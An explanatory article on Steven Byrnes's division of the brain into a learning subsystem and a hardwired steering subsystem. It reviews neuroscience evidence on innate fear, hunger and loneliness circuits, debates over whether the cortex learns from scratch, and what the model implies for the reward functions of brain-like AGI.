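# Innate drives and learned world models in the brain and in brain-like AGI

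## The two-part picture of the brain

Several writers on neuroscience and artificial intelligence divide the brain into two parts: a small, mostly hardwired part that supplies rewards and reflexes, and a much larger part that learns a model of the world and plans with it. They disagree about what the division explains. For example, a person on the couch after work may want to stay there but also want to be fit, which would mean going to the gym. One account holds that the wish to stay comes from a primitive core, the wish to be fit comes from the reasoning cortex (the folded outer sheet of the brain), and the person is undecided because the two parts are in conflict. Another account traces both wishes to the small hardwired part and treats the two parts as one machine. The disagreement also matters to engineers, because some researchers expect future AI systems to have the same two parts.

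### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an animal or a computer program by grading what it does, without showing it the right answer. The learner acts, receives a number for how good or bad the present moment is, and changes so that highly graded behaviour becomes more frequent. The reward function is the rule that computes this number. A chess program's reward function can be as simple as one point for a win and minus one for a loss, but an animal's would have to cover food, pain, warmth and much else.

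Suppose a rat is in a corridor with three compartments in a row, A, B and C, and there is cheese in C. The reward function gives 10 for eating the cheese and nothing for anything else. The reward at A is zero whichever way the rat turns, so the reward function alone gives it no reason to walk towards C. The rat also needs a value function, which is a learned estimate of how much reward lies ahead. Designers usually count later rewards for less. If each step of delay takes off a tenth, the correct values are 10 in C, 9 in B and 8.1 in A. An untrained rat doesn't have these estimates. When it wanders into C and eats the cheese, its estimate for C rises. On a later run, stepping from B into C raises the estimate for B, because C now has a high estimate, and the estimate for A rises after that. The reward function stays the same throughout. If someone then takes the cheese away, the estimates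 will be too high, and the rat will keep setting off from A until they fall.

A rat that has explored the whole building also has a world model, a learned system that predicts what will happen, including what would follow from a possible action. If the door between B and C is shut, a rat without a world model has to find another route by trial and error, but a rat with one can imagine taking the side passage, predict that it ends at the cheese, and go that way. The second rat is planning, which means thinking up courses of action, predicting where each would lead, and picking one whose predicted result has a high value. Researchers call reward learning "model-based reinforcement learning" when it is combined with planning and "model-free" when the learner has no world model.

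Actor-critic is a common way of organising the learner. Gwern (2026), in an explanation for schoolchildren, starts from a cruder method called REINFORCE, in which one artificial brain plays many games. The method strengthens every neuron that fired during a win and weakens every neuron that fired during a loss, even one that did something good. This works on average. An actor-critic system improves on it by adding a second brain, the critic, which evaluates the first brain, the actor, as it plays. The critic learns the value function, so the actor can get feedback before the game ends, because a move that raises the critic's estimate was probably a good one.

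In these terms, staying on the couch is rewarding now and going to the gym is rewarding only months later, so the gym can compete only if the person has learned to predict its reward. This doesn't settle where in the brain the appeal of being fit originates, and accounts of inner conflict disagree about that.

### A large learner and a small source of rewards

The most detailed version of the two-part picture comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. His *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (2022, revised 2026) sorts brain regions by whether they are useful to the animal before they have learned anything. A region that learns from scratch at first produces signals that help the animal no more often than chance would. A neural network with newly randomized connection strengths is similarly unhelpful, as is a blank flash drive before someone writes to it.

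Byrnes puts more than 90% of the human brain by volume in this class and calls it the Learning Subsystem. It includes the cortex, the hippocampus (a part of the cortex that stores memories of events), the striatum (which helps select actions), the amygdala (best known for its role in fear) and the cerebellum (which helps coordinate movement). Genes still supply the learning rules and large-scale wiring of these regions, so this is not the old doctrine that the mind is a blank slate. The rest of the brain is the Steering Subsystem, mainly the brainstem and the hypothalamus, which regulates hunger, temperature and hormones. This subsystem works from birth. The boundary is a hypothesis, and evolutionary psychologists who believe in inborn modules of thought would classify much more of the brain as innate.

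Byrnes's *Two subsystems* (2022, revised 2026) describes the contents of the Steering Subsystem as "business logic", a programmers' term for code that meets a particular real-world requirement, such as attaching the right supplementary form to a tax return from Texas. The brain's equivalents are rules such as "when cold, raise goosebumps". Another rule responds to undernourishment by producing a feeling of hunger, starting to reward the cortex for getting food, and reducing fertility and growth. Some of these rules act without help from the learner. Mice, for instance, have a brainstem circuit that detects a bird overhead and connects directly to a circuit for running away. Mice need this circuit because a hawk would usually kill a mouse before it could learn to flee by trial and error.

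Other rules train the learner. Byrnes calls a hardwired component of the reward function an innate drive, or primary reward, and uses innate drives to explain how similar learning machinery can acquire very different skills. A squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts in autumn, while a human's might reward gaining social status (Byrnes concedes that this is oversimplified). Each cortex then learns whatever leads to reward. Similarly, the same learning algorithm can master chess with one reward signal and the board game Go with another.

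An innate drive differs from a goal. "I want to get out of debt" is a goal, but a person learns the concept of debt, in the Learning Subsystem, years after birth. Genes cannot wire a brainstem circuit to a concept that does not exist yet. In Byrnes's view, goals therefore arise from the interaction between innate drives and learned content. This picture is incomplete without an account of how a circuit with no concept of money could come to favour a plan for repaying debt.

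### From the triune brain to two subsystems

The idea of a primitive brain inside an advanced one is much older than Byrnes's version, and its most famous form is wrong. In the 1960s, the American physician and neuroscientist Paul MacLean proposed that the human forebrain is "triune", made up of three formations that date from reptiles, early mammals and recent mammals. In his model, the innermost formation, popularly called the "lizard brain", handled movement and basic life functions, the limbic system around it handled emotion, and the outer neocortex handled reasoning. *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* (Steffen, Hedges and Matheson, 2022) quotes MacLean comparing the three to biological computers, each with "its own special intelligence, its own subjectivity". The astronomer Carl Sagan helped popularize the theory. An article from McGill University describes the resulting popular image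 of a crocodile, a mouse and a human being inside one head, fighting for control of the body.

As Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen pointed out in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (2020), neurobiologists discarded the theory long ago, but it remains common in introductory psychology textbooks. The theory's first problem is its account of evolution. Reptiles have structures that correspond to both the limbic and neocortical regions. *Art therapy and neuroscience* (2024) points out that they would have neither if evolution had added the layers in turn. Even the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, had forerunners of all three supposed layers, including the pallium, the tissue that became the neocortex, the hippocampus and part of the amygdala in the human line. The difference between species is in the proportions of these parts. Steffen and colleagues compare this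 to an elephant's trunk, which is a snout of unusual proportions, not a new organ on top of a snout.

They also dispute that the layers are independent. An emotional response involves activity in the cortex and brainstem as well as the limbic system. The hippocampus, which is part of the limbic system, is involved more in memory than in emotion. Neuroscientists have not found a fear circuit that stays inactive until danger activates it. Brain networks are always active to some degree, and their relative activity changes.

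The two-part picture developed alongside this theory and for a long time shared its vocabulary. In the book *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Jeff Hawkins, a computer engineer who turned to brain theory, divides the brain into a "new brain", the neocortex, and an "old brain", everything else. The neocortex is a sheet about 2.5 millimetres thick and the size of a large dinner napkin, and Hawkins regards it as the organ of intelligence. It learns a model of the world that, like a map, has no goals of its own. Hawkins attributes urges to the old brain and uses this division to explain inner conflict.

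Byrnes credits Hawkins's writings with pushing him towards a two-part view. His earlier essay *Inner alignment in the brain* drew the line roughly where Hawkins does, between a neocortex that learns and plans and "subcortical structures" that calculate its rewards. His later division into Learning and Steering depends only on whether a structure has to learn before it is useful, not on where it sits or when it supposedly evolved. This change moves several large structures across the line.

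| Structure | MacLean | Hawkins | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstem | Reptilian | Old brain | Steering |
| Hypothalamus | Limbic | Old brain | Steering |
| Striatum | Reptilian | Old brain | Learning |
| Amygdala and hippocampus | Limbic | Old brain | Learning |
| Neocortex | Recent mammalian | New brain | Learning |

Byrnes calls the triune theory "rubbish" but admits that his own picture resembles it. In his account, though, neither part came first. The earliest vertebrates already had a simple learner in the ancestor of the cortex, and a simple brainstem and hypothalamus to steer it. The arrangement may be older still. Fruit flies have a learning centre called the mushroom body, which may share an ancestor with the cortex. Odour signals in the fly run both to the mushroom body and to a separate region, the lateral horn, much as Byrnes's scheme would predict.

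On this view, both parts have expanded in the human line, but the learning part makes up most of the brain's volume. Byrnes cites figures for the telencephalon, a division of the brain that mostly coincides with the cortex and striatum. It makes up 87% of brain volume in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 77% in certain parrots, 51% in chickens, 45% in crocodiles and 22% in frogs. The parrots nearly match chimpanzees, which does not fit a simple progression from reptile to mammal to human.

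The version with two subsystems therefore avoids the evolutionary objection. It also avoids the objection about independence if the two parts constantly exchange signals and neither is a mind by itself, since we would then expect joint activity across the brain. But a writer who gives each part a will of its own, and has them struggle for control, repeats much of what MacLean got wrong.

In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes names *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology* (2017), by George Ellis and Mark Solms, as the closest match in the literature to his two-part division. Ellis and Solms split the brain into "hard-wired" and "soft-wired" domains at a similar boundary. Adam Marblestone, who suggested in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialised training signals for different parts of the cortex, has more recently adopted both of Byrnes's subsystems in the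 magazine *Asterisk*. He approaches them from machine learning. A neural network needs an architecture, a learning rule and a training signal, and Marblestone thinks that AI researchers have largely mastered everything except the training signal. He would look to the Steering Subsystem for ideas about how to design one.

Marblestone also explains why the brain's reward function has to include so many different rewards. Survival and reproduction could not serve as the reward, because an animal that died or failed to mate would get the signal too late to learn from it. It needs early and frequent rewards, for food and warmth but also for play, exploration and company. Marblestone considers the theory well supported in outline but "far from validated in its details".

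### Brain-like AGI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a loose term for AI that could do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical kind that would learn and plan by the same main principles as the human brain. It would be a model-based reinforcement learner, roughly of the actor-critic kind, with a reward function that its programmers write. It would not have to copy the brain neuron by neuron, and Byrnes doubts that it would need a physical body. He describes the brain's algorithm as a variation on model-based reinforcement learning that researchers have not yet invented.

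The definition covers both subsystems, and here Byrnes disagrees with Hawkins. Hawkins argues that a machine neocortex would be harmless because, like a map, it would have no goals of its own. Byrnes replies that to get anything done, a machine would also need a source of motivation, and that its safety would depend on what that source rewards. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, the preprint of his series, he describes a "reward function slot" in the source code, where programmers can put any reward function they like. He argues that the wrong one would produce an AGI with no concern for human welfare, and that nobody yet knows the right one.

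The leading language models in December 2026 have a different design. Byrnes thinks their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitating human text, and Marblestone adds that their knowledge stays fixed once training ends, whereas a brain keeps learning. Byrnes does not expect such models to reach general intelligence. He guesses that superintelligent brain-like AGI is 5 to 25 years away, but allows that it could take less time or more. Many AI researchers think that sufficiently large language models will reach general intelligence without a brain-like design, and Marblestone grants that if they are right, Byrnes's model of the brain has little to offer AI safety.

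## What is innate and what is learned: the evidence

Byrnes's division rests on two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain ready-made circuits for drives and reactions, and the evidence for this is strong. The second is that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum do nothing useful until they have learned to. This is harder to test, and part of the dispute is about what should count as learning.

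### What the hardwired part does

Swallowing shows that a hardwired circuit can control a complex behavior. Neurons in the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, activate dozens of head muscles in a precise order. They also adjust to the animal's breathing, so that food stays out of the airway, and to what is in the mouth and stomach. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, count swallowing as one of hundreds of such routines.

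Some routines, such as vomiting, release hormones as well as moving muscles. Others produce a whole reaction, such as laughing or running from a predator. The Steering Subsystem also sends signals to the Learning Subsystem, most importantly the reward signal.

"Hardwired" circuits can still change with experience. Byrnes cites a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes a mouse more aggressive the more fights it has won, and one in rats that raises the appetite for salt after repeated, dangerous salt shortages. He compares such circuits to a computer program with a counter. The program stores only one or a few numbers that depend on experience, and storing more would not make it work better. A learning algorithm may adjust millions of values, and usually improves with size. Byrnes allows that there could be cases in between, but says that every real example he has met was clearly one or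 the other.

### Two sets of senses

Mammals have two visual systems, one in the visual cortex and one in the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain (the top of the brainstem) that receives signals directly from the eye. Taste also has two processing centres, one in the cortex and one in the medulla. The neuroscientist David Linden, in *The Accidental Mind*, treats this duplication as a sign of evolution's clumsy design, while *Two subsystems* argues that it is necessary.

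A dark shape expanding overhead triggers a mouse's hardwired escape from hawks. If the visual cortex learns from scratch, genes cannot connect the running circuit to a detector for such shapes there, because the cortex has no such detector at birth. It learns recurring patterns in whatever the mouse happens to see. Some group of its neurons may eventually respond to expanding dark shapes, but the genome cannot specify in advance which ones. In a second visual system, genes can build both the detector and its connection to the running circuit. The mouse still needs its cortex for patterns too specific for evolution to anticipate, like the smell of one particular tree.

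When a dark disk expands rapidly on a screen above their cage, imitating an approaching hawk, mice run for shelter or freeze. *The neural circuits of innate fear*, a 2016 review, reports reactions as fast as 250 milliseconds, which suggests a short path through the brain. One such path runs from the eye to the superior colliculus and on to the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region that starts the escape. *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) identified two groups of neurons in the superior colliculus with separate pathways, which explains how the same disk can produce either reaction.

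Closely related species can differ in this reaction. Baier, Reinhard and colleagues (2025), in *The neural basis of species-specific defensive behaviour in Peromyscus mice*, showed the same expanding shape to two sister species of deer mice. *Peromyscus maniculatus*, which lives in dense vegetation, mostly ran, while *P. polionotus* was slower to escape. The researchers traced the difference to the periaqueductal grey. Artificially activating neurons there made *P. maniculatus*, but not *P. polionotus*, speed up, and inhibiting them made *P. maniculatus* as slow to escape as *P. polionotus*. This is what we would expect if evolution adjusts innate reactions by altering brainstem circuits.

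In a related experiment from *A non-image-forming visual circuit mediates the innate fear of heights* (2024), mice whose primary visual cortex had been removed were worse at telling one place from another in a standard fear-learning test, so the surgery had damaged their vision. But on a high platform, they trembled and avoided the edge as much as intact mice did.

Two other results fit Byrnes's map less well. *Processing of visually evoked innate fear by a non-canonical thalamic pathway* (2015) traced a second route from the superior colliculus through the thalamus, a relay in the middle of the brain, to the amygdala. Mice whose amygdala was destroyed lost the full range of defensive responses to threats they saw. Byrnes classifies the amygdala as a structure that learns from scratch, so an untrained reaction should not depend on it. He allows for minor exceptions, and part of the amygdala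 could be one. The damage may also have disrupted a reaction that originates elsewhere. The second result, from the 2018 review *The Mouse Superior Colliculus*, is that mice stop moving at a flash of light, and do so less when experimenters silence certain neurons in the visual cortex. The boundary between the subsystems may therefore be less tidy than a list of brain regions suggests.

Experience can also override the innate reaction. Mice that repeatedly see the disk without harm gradually stop reacting, but pairing the disk with an electric shock quickly restores their fear. *Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses* (2025) found that the restored fear differs from the original. Responses in the superior colliculus and periaqueductal grey weakened as the mice got used to the disk and stayed weak when the fear returned. A group of cells in the hippocampus was necessary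 for the learned fear but not for the innate fear. Here, innate and learned fear of the same object do seem to depend on different parts of the brain.

*Overwriting an instinct* (Mederos, Blakely and colleagues, 2025) reports that certain areas of the visual cortex are crucial while a mouse is learning to suppress its escape, but not afterwards. The learned change is in the ventrolateral geniculate nucleus, a structure below the cortex. So a structure outside Byrnes's Learning Subsystem can store what the cortex has trained it to do. This is compatible with his picture if the stored change is simple, such as stronger suppression of escape, but it would be a problem if the nucleus turned out to store many detailed lessons.

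### Hunger and the need for company

The hypothalamus contains separate groups of neurons for separate needs. The best known are the AgRP neurons, named after a protein they produce, which promote hunger. Neighbouring POMC neurons promote fullness. Hunger affects much more than eating. For example, Byrnes writes that the hypothalamus makes an underfed animal less sensitive to pain, presumably because the animal has to keep looking for food even when hurt.

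In rodents, experimenters have produced thirst, breathlessness, itching and nausea by stimulating particular groups of cells. Chen and Macosko also collect cases of people who felt despair, shame or extreme generosity when doctors stimulated their midbrain or hypothalamus. These cases count against the idea that the hardwired part deals only with "animal" needs. However, they are individual patients, and stimulation can affect distant regions, so the cases do not show that shame is located at the stimulated site.

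Social needs are the most interesting test because company seems a much more abstract thing to want than salt. Marblestone points to work at Caltech on a hypothalamic circuit that controls mating by combining the animal's internal state with social contact. The most thorough study of social need so far is *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (Liu, Rahman and colleagues, 2025). Homeostasis means keeping something at a steady level, as hunger does with food, and the study's hypothesis was that the hypothalamus regulates company in the same way.

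The researchers separated adult female mice that had grown up together, kept them alone for up to five days, and then gave them ten minutes with a sister. In all six strains, the isolated mice spent more time than usual in contact with their sisters. The effect grew with each day alone, and an hour of company satisfied the need built up over five days. Some strains reacted much more strongly than others, so genes affect how strong the need is.

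Miniature microscopes then showed two groups of neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus, a part of the hypothalamus. The isolation neurons were active while a mouse was alone and went quiet as soon as it had company. The reunion neurons were quiet while it was alone and became active when it had company. To test whether these neurons cause the behaviour, the team altered them so that light would switch them on or off, and used seven to eleven mice in most conditions. Switching on the isolation neurons made mice that already had company seek more of it. The mice also avoided a chamber where the light came on, so the activity is evidently unpleasant. Switching off the same neurons in lonely mice made them seek less contact. Switching on the reunion neurons also made lonely mice seek less contact, but they preferred the chamber where the light came on.

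The wiring between the groups explains much of this. Most reunion neurons are inhibitory, and some connect directly to the isolation neurons, so company shuts down the signal that a mouse needs it. Reunion neurons also connect to the ventral tegmental area, which sends the striatum dopamine, a chemical messenger closely tied to reward learning. Dopamine levels in the striatum rose when the mice met again. This looks like a route by which a hardwired circuit could reward a learner for finding company.

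The hypothalamus detects company mostly through touch. Mice that could hear and smell their sisters through a perforated divider, but not touch them, sought as much contact after three days as mice kept entirely alone. Isolated mice sought less company after thirty trips through a tunnel lined with soft cloth, while trips through a bare tunnel made no difference. The cloth quieted more than 90% of the isolation neurons and excited about 35% of the reunion neurons.

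The tunnel result supports Byrnes's picture particularly well. A mouse has to learn who its sisters are, but genes can wire up a response to gentle touch. A circuit built on such a crude cue should respond to cloth as well as to a sister, and the mouse circuit does. The study is limited as evidence about innateness because its subjects were all adult females with plenty of social experience. It also doesn't fully explain human loneliness, which a letter from a friend can relieve without any touch, so learned thoughts must somehow reach the hardwired circuits.

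### Cell types and brain volume

If evolution built many separate rules into the hypothalamus and brainstem, those regions should contain many specialised kinds of neuron. A general-purpose learning system could work with a few kinds repeated many times. Neuroscientists long expected to find more variety in the cortex. One estimate, made before modern methods of measuring gene activity in single cells, was that the cortex had as many as 1,000 cell types.

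In 2023, several groups published atlases of the whole mouse brain that sort neurons by which genes are active in them. They list thousands of types, with the greatest variety in the brainstem, the hypothalamus and other deep regions. Different areas of the cortex largely share the same types, with modest local variations. The same is true within the striatum and within the cerebellum.

Chen and Macosko argue that the two subsystems follow different scaling laws. In their account, the number of cell types in a region is proportional to *N*^*k*, where *N* is its number of neurons, and *k* is below 1 in the learning regions and above 1 in the steering regions. Doubling the number of neurons would therefore less than double the number of cell types in a learning region, but more than double it in a steering region. This would also help explain how the human cortex could double in size relative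 to the chimpanzee's in about six million years, since evolution needed only to make more copies of existing parts.

Their preprint thanks Byrnes for inspiring the subsystem concept and for helping with the writing, so two more scientists have found his idea useful, but they did not arrive at it independently. The atlas data are better evidence because they do not depend on his theory, but they bear mainly on the first of his two claims. A cortex with few cell types could still have useful connections at birth if simple rules produced them.

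Byrnes's figures for brain volume have a similar limitation, because they measure the size of the regions he assigns to the Learning Subsystem but don't show whether those regions really start out useless. The cortex and striatum make up about 80% of the human brain and the cerebellum about 10%. He used to say that 96% of the brain learns from scratch, but in 2024 he lowered this to "more than 90%" after deciding he had been wrong to include the whole thalamus and the pallidum, a structure next to the striatum.

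### Does the cortex learn from scratch?

Genes can still shape learning in many ways under this claim. Byrnes would accept 50,000 different learning algorithms in different patches of cortex, provided that each patch had to learn before it was useful. For example, convolutional neural networks, a common design for recognising images, have a built-in assumption that useful patterns are local and can appear anywhere in a picture. This assumption greatly speeds up learning, but the connection strengths still start out random, so an untrained network can't recognise anything.

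Byrnes gives several arguments that the cortex is like this. One is that areas for vision, language and planning have similar structure, which a single learning algorithm given different inputs could explain. Similar artificial networks can likewise learn to produce text, images or music. He also cites a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, who claim that the cortex doesn't control a newborn's eye, face, head and limb movements, and gains control slowly over the first year and beyond. If so, whatever a newborn does well must come from outside the cortex. This is good evidence about movement, but the cortex might already be organised for seeing before it controls the limbs.

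Another argument concerns granule cells, tiny neurons that combine incoming signals in a huge number of different mixtures. The adult cerebellum has about 50 billion of them, more than half of the brain's neurons. Byrnes thinks the exact mixtures are random, because the genome seems too small to specify them all and even genetically identical fruit flies differ in the equivalent wiring. A neuron that receives random mixtures can do nothing useful until it has learned which of them matter. One commenter on Byrnes's chapter accepted this for the cerebellum and the fly but not for the cortex, where neighbouring cells tend to respond to similar things and connections between layers follow definite patterns that evolution could use.

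Byrnes says he is confident mostly because he has spent years trying to explain facts of psychology on the assumption that the cortex learns from scratch, and it has gone well. That is a reason to take the hypothesis seriously, but other people can't give his experience as much weight as he does without checking the explanations one by one.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador makes the best-known case for the other side in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019), which argues that most animal behaviour is innate. A colt can walk within hours of birth and a spider is born ready to hunt, and no known learning method is that fast. Deer mice dig burrows typical of their own species even when mothers of another species raise them. Innate behaviour also has an evolutionary advantage. If one species is at 98% of its adult ability at birth and a rival starts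 at 50% and needs a month to catch up, more of the first species will survive to breed, other things being equal.

The genome is too small to list every connection in a large brain. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or 6 billion bits. The brain has about 10^11 neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or at least 10^14 connections. Specifying the target of one connection takes log₂(10^11), or about 37 bits. Specifying 10^14 targets would therefore take about 3.7 × 10^15 bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador calls this mismatch the "genomic bottleneck" and concludes that genes must encode compact wiring rules, which give the animal a scaffold for learning quickly.

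A short set of inherited rules may be enough to build a useful circuit, so the bottleneck may help Byrnes less than it might seem to, even though it shows that most of the cortex's fine detail cannot be inherited. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, tested this with artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). Their main network had about 600,000 connection strengths and had to recognise handwritten digits. A second, much smaller network represented the genome and used the labels of any two neurons to calculate the strength of the connection between them. They trained the two networks in alternation, so that the large one settled on a solution that the small one could reproduce.

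The large network got 94% of digits right before any training of its own, using a "genome" 322 times smaller than the network it described. A randomly wired network got 10%, and a fully trained one about 98%. With a genome 1,038 times smaller, the large network still got 79%. On a harder task, recognising photographs of things like cats and aeroplanes, a network with a genome 92 times smaller got 76% right before training, compared with 89% after full training.

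These networks began ahead but then improved only as fast as any other network at that level. Wiring inherited from digits even slowed learning when the new task was recognising clothes. Wiring inherited from photographs did better when the new task was reading house numbers, but only if the team passed on the first layers, which respond to simple features. Passing on the last layers slowed learning. The experiment shows that compact wiring rules can make an artificial network skilled at recognising images before any training. Whether a genome could do the same for a cortex remains open. The experiment involved roughly 100-fold to 1,000-fold compression, far less than the 600,000-fold gap in the human brain. The team also trained its artificial genomes with a method unavailable to evolution, and did not intend them as a realistic model of how brains develop.

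Byrnes replies that Zador treats the whole brain as one thing. If the brainstem produces an innate behaviour, that behaviour is not evidence against a cortex that learns from scratch. The brainstem may well produce walking in colts, and spiders have no cortex. Zador's argument is stronger for structures that Byrnes says learn from scratch, such as the hippocampus. Rat pups form a map of their surroundings there the first time they explore outside the nest. But Zador says that only the tendency to form maps is innate and that the rat has to learn their content, which Byrnes could accept.

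Faces are harder to explain. Human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, and monkeys raised without seeing a face prefer faces when they first see them. Even human fetuses reportedly recognise face-like shapes. Byrnes thinks that a detector in the brainstem directs a newborn's attention to faces, which gives the cortex plenty of examples to learn from. This would explain the preference for faces better than the ability to tell them apart, unless infants learn to do that very quickly. People who lose an area of cortex that specialises in faces have lasting trouble with them, but this doesn't settle whether the specialisation is innate, because the area could have acquired it through experience.

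Byrnes is also wary of experiments on newborns. Researchers have disputed for decades whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, though two respected books state it as fact. Flashing lights or bursts of music also make newborns stick out their tongues. Even when a result is solid, the infant may have learned the behaviour (a three-month-old has been awake for about four million seconds), or its brainstem may be responsible.

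A little innate equipment could also support a lot of learning. Marblestone describes a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that has a built-in detector for events in which one thing sets another moving. The model uses this detector to learn what hands look like. If it also has a face detector to locate the eyes, it can then learn to tell where people are looking, on the assumption that eyes tend to follow hands. An infant built like this would soon show learned knowledge that looked innate.

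The evidence that is hardest for Byrnes to explain comes from before birth. Waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina before the eyes open and help organise the visual cortex. Animals whose eyelids were sewn shut before they could see still have cortical neurons tuned to edges at particular angles. The commenter who disputed the role of granule cells took this as evidence that the cortex is well organised before it has any experience. Byrnes asked whether the cortex would still be well organised without the waves. Apparently it would not. According to the commenter, blocking them harms the visual cortex about as much as being born without eyes would.

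Byrnes suggests that the waves are fake sensory data on which the cortex trains. That is reasonable, but it changes the claim. If training on internally generated patterns counts as learning, the cortex may be useful at birth, and Byrnes concedes that calling it useless then is an oversimplification. The commenter objected that there is no clear moment at which the cortex stops being built and starts to learn. Researchers could still test the hypothesis by blocking all the activity that could train a patch of cortex, then checking whether the patch produces useful behaviour. If it did, that would count against the hypothesis. If blocking the activity always left the cortex useless, that would support it.

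### What survives if the cortex is partly prewired

Even if the critics are right that genes give the cortex a head start, with edge detectors, a rough template for faces and some preparation for language, the Steering Subsystem would still exist. The experiments on hunger, loneliness and escape identify particular circuits and show what happens when researchers switch them on or off, and those results don't depend on how the cortex begins. A person would also still have to learn most of what adults care about, and would need innate rewards to make it attractive.

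If genes built some detectors into the cortex, Byrnes's explanation of the duplicate senses would be weaker. It assumes that genes cannot encode the location of a given cortical detector, but they could encode the location of one they had built. A hardwired fear or reward might then respond directly to a cortical face template. The superior colliculus would still be faster and work in newborns, which could explain why evolution kept it. Byrnes's inference that any unlearned skill must come from outside the cortex, striatum and cerebellum would fail.

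His account of motivation would be at risk only if the cortex had innate preferences that didn't depend on the hypothalamus or brainstem, because some human desires could then originate in the cortex. Most of Zador's examples are like an inherited edge detector, which helps an animal see but doesn't make it want anything. The monkeys' liking for faces might be an innate cortical preference, but a detector in the brainstem would explain it equally well.

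## How hardwired circuits judge learned thoughts

When someone considers buying a cake or paying off a credit card, a pattern of activity in the cortex represents the cake or the debt. If innate drives make such plans attractive or unattractive, hardwired circuits must respond to that pattern. But, as with the mouse's visual cortex, genes cannot specify which neurons those circuits should connect to. Any theory that combines a learned world model with a hardwired source of rewards has to solve this interface problem.

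### Concepts at unknown addresses

In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner compares the genome's problem with that of engineers who want an AI to value trees and plan to reward it according to how many trees its world model contains. Before training, the engineers can't write a program that reads off this number, because they don't know which circuits will come to encode "tree". Turner argues that the genome faces the same obstacle with "death", so genes can't build a circuit that detects thoughts of death and responds with fear. By the same argument, they can't build one that detects when a person is thinking about family, considering an affair, or looking at someone of higher status.

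Genes do have access to raw sensory signals, because the cells that carry signals out of the retina are in a predictable place. Turner doesn't object to an innate detector for cute faces that works this way. But most human values would have to develop indirectly, from fairly simple rewards and learning rules.

One objection to the argument is that concepts might form in predictable places, with everyone learning edges in one area, shapes in the next, and people somewhere beyond that. Turner replies that the brains of people born blind develop a very different layout. A circuit that relied on the usual location to detect the concept "person" would miss it in someone born blind, who would then lack whatever concern for others the circuit was supposed to produce. Turner's personal guesses at the chance that evolution had found some other way to detect such thoughts were under 4%, later about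 8%, and then 3%.

The main reply is that evolution had solved much of the problem before the cortex evolved. Animals without brains find food and avoid danger, so their genes already specified goals of a sort. A commenter on Turner's essay argued that evolution connected the cortex to these older control circuits through interoception, the sense of the body's internal state. The cortex learns to predict signals such as hunger or a racing heart, and so ties its own concepts to them. Thinking about a dangerous-looking man with a weapon is then enough to set off an old bodily fear reaction. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed the older circuits, but asked what evidence there was that they give genes access to abstract concepts.

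Another commenter proposed "proxy matching", in which a crude innate detector guides the learning of a better one. A newly hatched chick follows any large moving thing that stays nearby. This is usually its mother, and the chick soon learns what she looks like. If it is a human or a glider, the chick becomes attached to that instead. Turner accepts this account of chicks but not the wider conclusion, because a chick can see its mother, while it is much harder to say what crude detector could pick out the thought that someone is cheating you.

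The two sides agree on more than the exchange suggests. Neither thinks that genes specify where learned concepts end up in the brain, and both allow that a simple signal can shape what an animal learns to care about. A comment on *The heritability of human values* offers a guess at how much learning would have to add. Describing the brain's innate reward circuitry might take thousands of lines of pseudocode, while describing everything an adult likes and wants might take millions or billions. Turner's critics are vague about how a simple signal comes to be tied to the right concept, but Byrnes has a detailed proposal for that.

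### From a thought to a verdict

According to Byrnes, genes only have to provide a signal when something sweet is in the mouth. A learning algorithm can then discover which neurons tend to be active just before that signal, such as the neurons for "cake", so genes don't have to specify where those neurons are. Byrnes calls a learned predictor of this kind a Thought Assessor. He thinks the brain has hundreds or thousands of them, mostly in the striatum and closely related structures, including part of the amygdala. Each learns to predict a different signal from the Steering Subsystem, such as the one for a sweet taste, for goosebumps, or for releasing the stress hormone cortisol.

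The process begins when the cortex produces a thought, Byrnes's term for whatever the cortex is doing at the moment, such as recalling a face, whistling a tune or intending to stand up. The senses and the world model limit which thoughts are possible. Someone sitting at a desk in Boston can imagine scuba diving off Madagascar but can't sincerely think they are doing it.

The Thought Assessors then score the thought. The thought "I'm about to eat this candy" gets a high score for sweetness, even while the candy is still in its wrapper. Byrnes calls the full set of scores a scorecard. People's concepts differ enormously, but the scorecard has the same categories in everyone, so genes can build circuits that use it.

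The hardwired circuits, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, combine the scorecard with signals about pain, hunger and other bodily states, and with the brainstem's own sensory signals. They may respond by releasing hormones or making the mouth water. They also produce valence, which in Byrnes's account is the brain's overall assessment of whether the current thought or plan is good or bad. If the valence is positive, the thought grows stronger and can move the muscles or bring up further thoughts. If it is negative, the brain drops the thought and the cortex produces another.

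This lets an animal compare plans one after another. A person thinks of going to the gym, then of going to a café, and whichever thought has the higher valence tends to persist. Byrnes argues that the brain can't hold both plans at once, because each would need a different pattern of activity in the same neurons. Consistent with this, recordings from the hippocampus show rats at a fork in a maze imagining first one route and then the other. Byrnes suspects that the mechanism has very simple ancestors. Some bacteria swim straight and occasionally turn in a random direction. They turn less often while conditions are improving, so they drift towards better places.

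Each round also trains the learned parts. The Thought Assessors adjust their predictions to match what the hardwired circuits did, and the cortex becomes more likely to produce thoughts like those that had high valence. The world model also learns by predicting the next sensory input and comparing the prediction with what arrives, so no innate circuit has to evaluate those predictions.

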